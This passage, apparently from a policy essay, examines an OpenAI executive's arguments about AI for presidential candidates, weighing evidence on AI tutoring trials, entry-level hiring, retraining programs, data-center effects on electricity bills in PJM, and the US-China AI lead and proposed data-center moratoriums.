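The clearest warning comes from a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practice mathematics with an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or only their books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hint version by 127%. The students then took an exam without AI. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who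 had practiced without AI, and students who had used the hint version scored about the same.

Students in that trial apparently used the ordinary chatbot to get answers, and so learned less. The hint version removed this harm, but the large gains students made with it during practice disappeared in the exam. A school that judged either tool by students' homework would have concluded that it worked very well.

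Other trials have found gains. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, also from 2025, secondary-school students attended after-school English sessions for six weeks, using a GPT-4 chatbot with teachers present. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with students who weren't offered a place. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching rather than the AI.

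A smaller trial by Google and the tutoring company Eedi had a better comparison. In 2025, 165 students at five British secondary schools received online help either from human tutors alone or from a Google model whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. Students who had the model's help solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. Both companies had an interest in the trial's success, and it was too small to be conclusive.

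A Stanford trial from 2024 is the most relevant to inequality. It gave 900 tutors access to an AI tool that suggested what to say to their students, who were about 1,800 children from underserved US communities. The students became 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was larger, at 9 points, for students whose tutors had low ratings, as Lehane would hope.

Three of these trials found gains when an adult supervised the AI or used it to teach, while the Turkish trial found harm when students could ask an ordinary chatbot for answers. This partly undermines Lehane's argument. Most students can already use a free chatbot at home, so a school ban would leave poorer children with access to the kind of AI that did harm in Turkey. But they would lose supervised tutoring, which richer parents could still buy.

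Handing out technology alone may do little to reduce inequality. In a randomized trial of about 300 rural schools in Peru, laptops had no effect on math or language scores. Putting AI into every school could also widen the gap Lehane wants to close, because a rich district that can train its teachers to use AI might benefit more from the same software than a poor one that can't.

He could also argue that children need to learn to use AI for work. Employers partly agree. IT-Online's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026) reports that AI literacy ranks first among the core skills in a World Economic Forum employer survey, but that seven of the top ten are non-technical. The tools also change fast, so a lesson on today's chatbot may be of little use to a ten-year-old by 2036, but the ability to notice when an answer is wrong will probably still be useful.

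These trials mostly tested models much weaker than those of late 2026. Stronger models could be better tutors, but they are also better at doing students' work for them. A sensible candidate could oppose both a blanket ban and putting ordinary chatbots in every classroom. Federal money could pay for supervised tutoring in poor districts first, if schools measure the results with exams students take without AI. OpenAI would prefer wider adoption and has offered US schoolteachers a free version of ChatGPT until June 2027.

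### Whether AI has reduced hiring

Lehane expects AI to eliminate some tasks, change others and create new jobs. So far there is little sign of mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4% in November 2026, although payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs*. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first 11 months of the year. That number is a poor guide to AI's effects, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and it leaves out people they never hired because of AI.

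Slower hiring is a more serious possibility. RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than its 2005–2019 trend would predict, according to an account of their report in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

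The 1.5 million figure is sensitive to the trend the researchers chose. The gap is 4.5% of the predicted total and has built up over about seven years since 2019. It would disappear if, for reasons unrelated to AI, white-collar employment would have grown about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly than before the pandemic. The researchers suggest two other causes, higher interest rates and companies correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. The fall since April 2023 doesn't depend on a trend, but both causes could explain it too.

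Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI helps isolate its effect. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Most of the difference came from companies hiring fewer young people, and the declines were concentrated in jobs where AI mainly replaces human tasks.

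The 19% is a gap between two groups of occupations, not a fall in the number of jobs. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* reports that young people's employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the others. If both groups started at 100, they are now at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% below 110. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the other occupations. The gap is still a problem for graduates, many of whom trained for the exposed jobs. About 63% of employed US graduates aged 22 to 27 work in professional, management, business or financial occupations, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*.

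Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, offer the main challenge to blaming AI. Using unemployment-insurance records, they found that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and leveled off afterwards. The change tracked interest rates, and once they accounted for those, exposure to AI after the release explained almost nothing more. They also analyzed more than ten million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onward were entering exposed jobs at lower rates, and that this gap opened before ChatGPT's release.

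Their timing argument is strong evidence that something other than ChatGPT started the decline, but weaker evidence that AI isn't adding to it now. Their unemployment records end in October 2025 and would mostly miss a fall in entry-level hiring, because graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap they measured persisted after they controlled for exposure to interest rates and excluded technology firms, and that it had kept widening since 2025, when it was 13%. But they also found that the gap shrank when they controlled for education and that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and they don't present their results as proof of causation.

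Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect in summer 2026, when new graduates were entering the job market. They found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. The result makes a sudden collapse unlikely, but it doesn't rule out the Stanford finding, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and took a job in a restaurant still counts as employed.

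Evidence from Europe suggests that the slowdown isn't limited to the United States. In France, vacancies have grown more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI than in others within the same sector, and there are similar gaps in Germany and Sweden, according to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026). The French shortfall affects jobs requiring several years' experience as much as entry-level ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Stanford study, which measured employment rather than vacancies. When a company stops recruiting, its experienced employees mostly keep their jobs, so the people who suffer most are those who don't have one yet.

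Some employers say openly that they are doing this. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 US companies, and two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring fewer people than they would without AI. Only two had eliminated a role and dismissed someone as a result, though nine had cut contractors. All 58 were Anthropic customers and the sample wasn't random, so the proportion is weak evidence about companies in general. But the interviews show how AI could reduce employment without many layoffs.

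AI has probably reduced hiring for some entry-level office jobs, but nobody has shown by how much. A candidate would be going well beyond the evidence by blaming AI for all 1.5 million missing jobs, or by saying that 4% unemployment proves there is no problem.

### What retraining can do

Lehane proposes giving workers better access to training and AI tools, with tax incentives for those who learn to use AI. He also points to jobs building data centers and power systems. Past training programs give reason to doubt that access alone will be enough.

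The largest US experiment tested services under the Workforce Investment Act, the main federal job-training law until Congress replaced it in 2014. In 28 areas, researchers randomly assigned jobseekers to one of three offers: basic services such as job listings, basic services plus individual help from staff, or both plus money for training. Over the next 30 months, people offered individual help earned more than those offered only basic services. Also offering training money didn't measurably increase earnings. Some people in the other groups found training elsewhere, and 30 months may be too short to see the full benefit, but the result is still discouraging for a policy built around paying for courses.

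Results are more mixed for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered retraining and other support to workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. A 2012 evaluation found that participants were earning less than similar unemployed workers four years later. The economist Benjamin Hyman made a more convincing comparison, using the fact that some government investigators approved applications more readily than others, so which of two similar workers got in was partly luck. He found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the annual benefit had faded by the end.

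The most successful programs train people for specific jobs that local employers are trying to fill. They usually screen applicants, teach both technical and workplace skills, and help graduates find jobs. In a review of randomized trials, Lawrence Katz and colleagues found that such programs raised earnings by more than a tenth, and in the best cases by about a third. One program, Year Up, gives young adults about six months of training and then a six-month internship. It produced large earnings gains that lasted for years, but cost about $28,000 a person.

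That price makes it hard to train everyone who might need help. *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million US workers may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. It estimates that only about one in seven of them could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining. Training the other 9.4 million at Year Up's price would cost about $260 billion, or $26 billion a year, while the main federal workforce law gives states about $3 billion a year. Many workers would need less help than Year Up provides, but a modest tax credit wouldn't pay for a program like it.

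Workers also need growing occupations to move into. The World Economic Forum's survey found that 44% of the occupations most similar to a declining one are also declining, and that cashiers have no similar occupation that employers expect to grow, according to IT-Online. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certification, so many people will need training for a license in healthcare or construction rather than a course in AI.

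Some evidence suggests that studying AI-related subjects helps graduates in the job market. Frank and colleagues found that graduates whose courses covered more of the skills language models can perform had shorter job searches after ChatGPT appeared. They also earned more in their first jobs if they entered occupations highly exposed to AI. But the syllabi dated from 2017 or earlier, so these students were learning subjects such as programming, not how to use ChatGPT. They may also have already been stronger students. The finding is a reason not to abandon those subjects, but it provides little evidence about short courses in AI tools.

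Training is an even less direct answer if companies have stopped hiring beginners. A graduate who can't get a first job usually lacks experience, which another course doesn't provide. Apprenticeships, subsidies for hiring young workers and Year Up's internships would address this more directly. Gene Sperling, who advised presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy, argues for full employment, with AI's gains paying for new jobs in caregiving, education and public services, according to Irwin and Brown. This would help workers whom companies no longer want, but the government would have to find the money and make sure the jobs were worth doing.

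According to Business Standard, OpenAI's April blueprint proposed that the government track AI's effect on wages and unemployment, and that workers get more benefits or training once those measures passed set thresholds. Lehane's essay apparently leaves this idea out, though it is useful because help could arrive without a new vote in Congress during each downturn. But a candidate who adopted it would have to choose the measures carefully. A threshold based on the national unemployment rate would probably not have been reached in November 2026, even if the Stanford researchers are right about young workers, but one based on hiring of people under 25 might have been.

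## Will AI make life cheaper or dearer?

Lehane's fourth question is whether AI will make life more affordable. As Key4biz paraphrases it, he would judge AI by whether it makes healthcare, education and public services more affordable, helps small businesses and lowers household costs, or mainly creates new wealth for a few people. This standard is demanding because AI can improve a service without making it cheaper.

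So far, AI's clearest measured effects on household costs are increases, and the savings are mostly still forecasts. Electricity has become more expensive in part of the country, and phones and computers have become more expensive everywhere.

### From cheap AI to cheap services

AI itself is getting cheaper quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 this year will cost about 8 cents next year.

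Cheaper AI may not lower the price of a doctor's visit much, because AI accounts for very little of that price. If a clinic charges $150 and spends $2 of it on software that writes the doctor's notes, making the software 13 times cheaper saves the clinic about $1.85, or just over 1% of the price. The other $148 goes to doctors, nurses, rent, insurance and billing staff. Larger savings have to come from AI doing work that people do now.

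The clinic first has to adopt a tool that saves time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at UCLA that randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI note-writing tools or to neither. One tool cut the time spent on notes by about 10% relative to the control group, and the other made no clear difference. Newer tools may do better, but a clinic can't see more patients until the minutes it saves add up to whole appointments.

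Regulation limits how much of the work AI can take over. In his January essay, Lehane argued that current licensing rules make no sense in an AI economy and that, with modest reforms, a home health worker could deliver primary care. There is some evidence that licensing raises prices. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner et al., 2016) found that children's checkups cost 3% to 16% more in states that restricted what nurse practitioners could do without a doctor. But nurse practitioners have years of clinical training, so this doesn't show whether a home health worker with a chatbot would be safe. States control most licensing, so a president could do more by changing what Medicare pays for.

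Even if the clinic's costs fall, patients pay less only if it has to lower its prices. If AI saves the clinic $30 a visit and patients can easily compare clinics, competition should push the price toward $120. But it may be the only clinic in town, or an insurer may have agreed to the $150 price in advance while the patient pays a fixed $25. The clinic's owners, its staff, the insurer or the AI company could then keep the saving. The clinic could also use AI to record more diagnoses and bill for a more complex visit, which would raise spending.

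*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots saved Danish workers about 3% of their time, and that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached them as higher pay. The study didn't measure prices, so it is unclear how much of the rest went to employers and how much to customers.

Some services could become more expensive because AI makes workers in other industries more productive, a mechanism the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. If AI doubles what a programmer can produce and programmers' pay rises, hospitals may have to pay nurses more to keep them from changing careers, even though each nurse still cares for the same number of patients. People could afford the higher hospital prices if their own pay had risen too, but a fall in labor's share of income would make such raises less likely.

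Small businesses could benefit sooner. A bakery that replaces $500 of bookkeeping with a chatbot gets the saving immediately and keeps it at least until rival bakeries do the same and cut their prices. In public schools and government offices, savings would mean lower taxes or better service rather than lower prices. Nobody seems to have measured an AI-driven fall in what patients or students pay, so a candidate who promises one should explain who will make providers pass on their savings.

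### How a data center changes an electricity bill

The best-documented increases are in the territory of PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds auctions for capacity, a power plant's promise to be available when demand is highest. Electricity suppliers pay for capacity on top of the electricity itself and pass the cost on to their customers.

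PJM pays every plant that sells capacity in an auction the same price, which is set by the most expensive plant it needs. Suppose 100 plants each bid $50 and another bids $200. If PJM needs 100 plants, it pays $5,000 in total. If a new data center raises the number to 101, PJM pays each plant $200, or $20,200 in total. A 1% rise in demand has quadrupled the total cost. The data center pays $200 of that, and the other customers pay $15,000 more than before.

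Something similar has happened in PJM. Its independent market monitor estimated that including data centers and other large new users raised the cost of the capacity auction for the year starting in June 2026 by 82.1%, but the amount of capacity by only 0.7%. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, cites the estimate.

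High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, which would eventually lower prices. But in July 2026, PJM bought only 525 megawatts of capacity from new and upgraded plants and fell 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement, according to its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). A study cited by Lahvis and colleagues found that new gas projects in PJM took an average of 7.4 years to go from application to connection agreement. Until new plants arrive, most of the extra money goes to the owners of existing ones.

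Data centers also need new power lines. If a utility builds a $100 million line for a data center, it might divide the cost according to each customer's share of peak demand. If the data center accounts for 20% of that demand, it pays $20 million, and everyone else pays $80 million for a line they didn't need. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees how grid operators divide such costs across states. State commissions then decide how much of a utility's share households, shops and factories will each pay.

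According to Phillips, in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, Maryland's official ratepayer advocate says PJM's rules assign the state's residents $2 billion in capital costs for power lines that data centers made necessary. The advocate expects this to add about $1.6 billion to electricity bills over ten years. That would be about $6 a month per household if households paid all of it, and less if businesses paid part.

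A data center can also lower bills by sharing the grid's fixed costs. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its plants and wires and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 2.5 billion. If serving it adds $100 million to the utility's yearly costs, the charge can fall to 8.8 cents for everyone, but if it adds $400 million, the charge rises to 11.2 cents. Other customers gain as long as the data center pays more than it adds to costs, which is most likely where the grid has spare capacity.

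OpenAI's *Stargate Community* makes this argument for a project in Michigan, where the power comes from existing plants and a new battery that the project pays for. OpenAI says the site will also help pay the local grid's fixed costs.

### A household in New Jersey

In New Jersey, the price of capacity rose from $53.60 per megawatt per day in the year to May 2025 to $269.92 in the following year, according to Lahvis and colleagues. A household that accounts for 3 kilowatts of peak demand, and whose supplier passes on the full auction price, would pay about $59 for capacity in the first year and $296 in the second, an increase of roughly $20 a month. That would raise a monthly bill of $110 by about 18%, which is similar to the 17% to 20% rise in the state's average bills in 2025.

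Data centers probably caused most of that increase. The market monitor estimated that including large new users raised the auction's cost by 174.3% and the amount of capacity by 1.7%. Without those users, the price would have been about $100 and the household would have paid about $110, so on these figures they account for around $186 of the $237. PJM also changed how much capacity it credits to each plant, which reduced the supply.

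The household would pay about $356 for the year starting in June 2028, when the price will be $325. Phillips reports that PJM's simulation put the price without a cap at $554.72, which would raise the household's bill to about $607. The cap would therefore save the household about $251 that year, but PJM warns that it can also discourage investment in new plants.

Across PJM, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Customers won't pay exactly these sums, because suppliers with their own plants or long-term contracts don't pay the auction price. The monitor also wants a separate auction for data centers, and these figures help its case. But PJM broadly agrees about the cause. It expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between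 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of them.

Some reports overstate how much data centers have raised power costs. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive 'irreversible' 76% electricity price spike* (2026) blames them for the whole of a 75.5% rise in PJM's wholesale power costs in the year to early 2026. Figures from Utility Dive (2026) for the previous year suggest they are only part of the explanation. Wholesale costs rose from $43.5 billion in 2024 to $67 billion in 2025, with capacity accounting for about $8 billion of the increase and electricity itself for about $14 billion. The price of electricity depends heavily on the price of natural gas, which was unusually cheap in 2024. Data centers also raise electricity costs by making PJM run costlier plants, but they don't explain the whole $14 billion.

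### Studies of the rest of the country

National studies are more reassuring. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, found that some of the largest rate increases came where electricity use had fallen. It says Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found similar results everywhere except in PJM. Utilities have also had to pay for storm damage, wildfire prevention and replacing old equipment, and these costs raise rates more when a utility has fewer sales to spread them over.

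But developers like to build where power is cheap and plentiful, so rates would be lower in places with growing demand even if data centers did nothing to reduce them. A Georgia Tech working paper partly avoids this problem by looking at what happened after a county got its first data center, and found a small average increase in rates. E3 cautions that researchers need to do more work to determine how today's large clusters affect rates. A county's first data center may have been much smaller than the campuses AI companies are planning now.

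The studies and the PJM figures are compatible. Extra demand is cheap to serve when there are spare plants and lines, and very expensive when there aren't, especially in a market that pays every plant the same price. A candidate who says data centers have raised everybody's bills therefore overstates the evidence. But the about 67 million people PJM serves, including nearly all of Pennsylvania, have good reason to blame data centers for higher bills. Lehane writes that likely Chinese influence operations have spread this complaint, as Stanciuc reports, but it is largely true in PJM.

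### Phones, water, jobs and taxes

The memory shortage raises costs even for people who live far from a data center. Data centers compete with phone and computer makers for memory chips, and chipmakers can't quickly expand production. According to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026), the market researcher IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026. Part of that rise comes from cheap models disappearing, so the price of any particular phone may go up by less. But people who buy cheap phones still lose out, because IDC expects the number of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

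Water is a more local problem, and companies can reduce it by recirculating the water that cools their computers. OpenAI says its planned data center in Pike County, Ohio, will use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people, once the cooling system is full. The site's design isn't final, and the estimate doesn't cover the gas plants that would power the site. Cooling systems that recirculate water tend to use more electricity than those that let it evaporate, so saving water can make the power problem slightly worse.

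Lehane responds to concerns about data centers partly by pointing to the jobs they bring. OpenAI expects the Ohio project to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 long-term jobs. It's unclear whether the first number counts people or years of work. If it counts years of work, only about 5,800 people would be working on the site on average. The 2,500 long-term jobs would matter a great deal in a county of about 27,000 people if local workers get them. But the construction work would end around 2032, and the county would need a plan for what comes next.

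Data centers can pay a lot of local property tax, but states often exempt their equipment from sales tax. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) says Ohio's exemption cost the state $11.6 billion in 2025, 11 times the original projection. The dollar figure seems too high, because Ohio's sales tax is about 8% at most, so the exemption would have had to cover more than $140 billion of purchases that year.

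Virginia has better figures. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission, put the cost of the exemption at $928 million in one year and found that data centers provided as much as 31% of local revenue where the industry was well established. A county can therefore benefit greatly from a project that loses the state money. States also compete for projects, so much of each tax break may only pay a company to build in one state rather than another. A president can't repeal state tax breaks, but Congress could discourage them, for example by attaching conditions to federal permits or grants.

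### Making data centers pay their own way

At the White House in March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centers. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's market monitor, told Utility Dive that they can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules. A company can pay its own electricity bill in full and still raise the auction price for everyone else, as with the data center that paid its $200 while other customers paid an extra $15,000.

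Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own power plants. Those that can't would buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. Data centers would then no longer raise the capacity price that households pay. But data center owners would still compete with utilities for gas, turbines and electricians, so this would only partly protect households.

OpenAI's Ohio project is an example of a data center bringing its own power. Its partners SB Energy and SoftBank say they will build at least 10 gigawatts of new generation, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). This is more than PJM's shortfall in July. The new plants would help households only if they were ready before the data center needed the power. Otherwise, it would have to draw on a grid that is already short of power.

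It's also risky to build power plants for data centers that may never arrive. PJM planned to buy about 6,800 megawatts in a special auction, but FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about how PJM would divide the costs (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). Utilities then lowered their forecasts of demand from data centers and other large users. By November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If PJM had already signed 15-year contracts for the full amount, customers might have spent those years paying for plants that nobody needed. Regulators can reduce this risk by making data center developers put up money before anyone builds for them.

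Data centers could also use less power at the few times when the grid is short. Gairola reports in *OpenAI Pledges to Shield American Households From AI Data Center Power Costs* that the utility serving OpenAI's planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, will be able to cut deliveries by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high. Cuts like this may be the cheapest remedy. Lahvis and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Yury Dvorkin and Abraham Silverman estimated that connecting data centers in PJM on interruptible terms would lower the system's costs by $15 billion to $16 billion a year. The data centers would have to pause some work, move it elsewhere or run their own generators, which is easier when training a model than when answering a customer's question.

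On November 5, OpenAI published a National Community Compact. In it, the company promises to avoid nondisclosure agreements in data-center deals, reduce power use at peak times and set local hiring goals, according to Bass (2026), in *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*. OpenAI also promises to pay the full cost of the electricity its campuses use and the infrastructure they need, and to provide financial guarantees in case it cancels a project.

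The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres* notes that the compact covers only future campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates. OpenAI gets much of its computing power from sites that other companies own or run, so the compact may leave out a large share of the electricity its products use. Anthropic's February pledge is closer to what households need because it covers price increases caused by the company's operations. But Anthropic would have to work out how much of an increase it had caused, and it could choose a method that made its share look small. OpenAI accepts that voluntary commitments are only a starting point and has asked governments to write similar rules into law.

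OpenAI also wants people to call data centers "compute campuses", Stanciuc reports, and it uses the name in the compact. "Campus" fairly describes a site with many buildings, but it also suggests a university, which most towns would rather host. The name doesn't reduce a site's use of electricity or water, and residents who already distrust a project could reasonably see it as an attempt to avoid discussing either.

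Rules that bind every company have wide support in principle. In September, the House voted 417 to 3 to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aimed to make large electricity users cover the extra grid costs they cause. The Senate blocked it in October. S. 5653, a separate Senate compromise on permits for energy projects, also includes protections for ratepayers. The consumer group Public Citizen called those protections "strong and sorely needed" but opposed the bill because it would weaken environmental laws and speed up gas-powered data centers.

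The next president could also act through FERC, by nominating its commissioners and choosing its chair. In June, FERC told grid operators that they seemed to lack adequate rules for connecting large users, and most of them filed proposals in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. Commissioners serve fixed terms and are supposed to be independent, so a candidate can't guarantee how they will vote. State commissions would still decide how much of each utility's costs households pay.

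A new president might not be able to affect bills in PJM for some time. The next capacity auction, due to run from December 9 to 15, 2026, covers June 2029 to May 2030 (Phillips, *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*). The market monitor warns that forecast demand from data centers could add another $5 billion to $10 billion to the cost. The monitor and several states' ratepayer advocates want PJM to postpone the auction until it removes data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). PJM's board refused, arguing that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable. If the auction goes ahead, PJM will have set capacity prices for the next president's first 16 months in office before the 2028 primaries begin.

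## Would a halt to data centers cost the United States its lead over China?

Lehane's fifth question is how a candidate would keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and his answer is mainly to keep building data centers. He warns that a world led by the United States will be very different from one in which the Chinese Communist Party sets the tone, according to Clubic's *OpenAI explique déjà comment parler d'IA aux candidats à la présidentielle américaine*. He was blunter in his January essay for midterm candidates, writing that no party or politician could be in the position of having "lost AI to the PRC" (China).

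Stanciuc describes a scenario that Lehane uses to illustrate the danger. Candidates at an early event in the Democratic contest raise their hands to support a moratorium on data centers. Six months later, the United States loses its lead because it lacks compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Lehane says this could be "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq".

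### From a raised hand to a lost lead

A pledge couldn't stop construction that quickly. Whether the event takes place in 2027 or early 2028, Trump will still be president six months later, and he has largely embraced AI. He could veto any national moratorium that Congress passed before January 2029.

A pledge could affect investment sooner. A 100-megawatt data center takes about 24 months to build in the United States and less than 12 in China, according to a Freedom Bunker opinion column that argues against moratoriums. If that is roughly right, a US project begun in mid-2027 would open in mid-2029, when the candidate who made the pledge might be president. Some lenders would hesitate to finance it, though some developers might hurry to finish before the inauguration.

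Lehane may mean only that a candidate who had promised to stop building would look foolish if China took the lead, whether or not the pledge was the cause. The scenario makes more sense on this reading, but it still requires the United States to lose its lead within months.

### How far ahead the United States is

The US lead over China in AI compute is very large and has been growing. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The US share of new compute was between 60% and 63% each year from 2022 to 2024 and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures.

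China looks a little stronger if we count all the compute its companies can use, wherever it is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts this at about an eighth of the world's total, much of it rented over the internet from data centers abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

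The US lead in models is much smaller. In May 2026, government testers at CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model they had tested, was about eight months behind the best US models. CAISI thinks the gap is widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which the gap has stayed fairly steady. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap is narrowing for open models, which anyone can download and which include the leading Chinese ones. It put them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

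The gap also depends on the task. In a joint US and British test of hacking ability, the best US models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2%. But in mathematics, DeepSeek's model nearly matched the best US models.

So an enormous advantage in compute gives US companies a lead of well under a year. This is partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would put US models about 13 months ahead without distillation, but only about 6.5 months ahead with it. Preventing distillation might therefore protect the lead as much as building many more data centers would.

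Each country has other strengths. Heffernan reports that the largest US cloud companies will spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, against $102 billion for China's main technology companies. But China publishes more AI research and can more easily supply new data centers with electricity. According to the Freedom Bunker column, China added 430 gigawatts of wind and solar power in 2025.

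### What the moratoriums would stop

Politicians and voters have backed several kinds of moratorium, and most are much narrower than the one in Lehane's scenario.

| Measure | What it would stop | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country | Until Congress passes a list of protections and expressly ends the moratorium |
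| Texas pauses, from August and September 2026 | Grid approvals for data centers of 75 megawatts or more, and environmental permits | No reported end date |
| About 40 local moratoriums, passed on November 3, 2026 | New projects in one town or county | Varies by place |
| Proposed halt on public land | Data centers on federal land | Until officials settle whether and where to allow them |

Bernie Sanders wrote the national proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, for the Senate. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill covers any data center that develops or runs AI models "at scale", as well as any that draws more than 20 megawatts and has the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI.

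The bill would stop data centers already under construction as well as the "new" ones mentioned in descriptions of it, because construction could neither start nor "proceed". It also bans upgrading existing data centers, and its definition of a data center includes the server racks, so a company that replaced its old chips with faster ones might be breaking the law. If regulators read the bill that way, it would freeze most US compute at once, rather than two years later when the next buildings were due to open.

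The bill's own conditions for ending the moratorium would be hard to meet. Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public. Future data centers could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or go ahead without the consent of affected communities. Congress would probably need years to agree on all this, though a later Congress could repeal the moratorium.

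The bill would also ban exports of chips for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. This would cut off legal sales to China, but also to allies such as Britain and Japan until they passed similar laws. The ban would also prevent US companies from getting around the moratorium by building in Canada.

When the sponsors announced the bill in March, AP expected it not to advance in either chamber, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Sanders renewed his call for a national moratorium within days of the midterms, but many Democrats disagree with him. Common Dreams reports that 21 members of the Senate Democratic caucus have since voted to advance a bill that would speed up permits for data centers.

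Moratoriums aren't only a Democratic idea, since Greg Abbott, the governor who ordered the Texas pauses, is a Republican. According to the Freedom Bunker column, the Texas pauses put almost 20% of planned US data center capacity at risk of delay. Gil reports in *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout* that the governors-elect of Texas and Georgia, both Democrats, have also called for pauses.

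Totoni and colleagues count 40 local moratoriums that passed on election day. Officials often use moratoriums to pause projects for six months or a year while they rewrite zoning rules, though voters can also approve lasting bans. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so a developer that loses one site can usually look for another. Finding one gets harder as more places refuse, because few sites have enough land and power.

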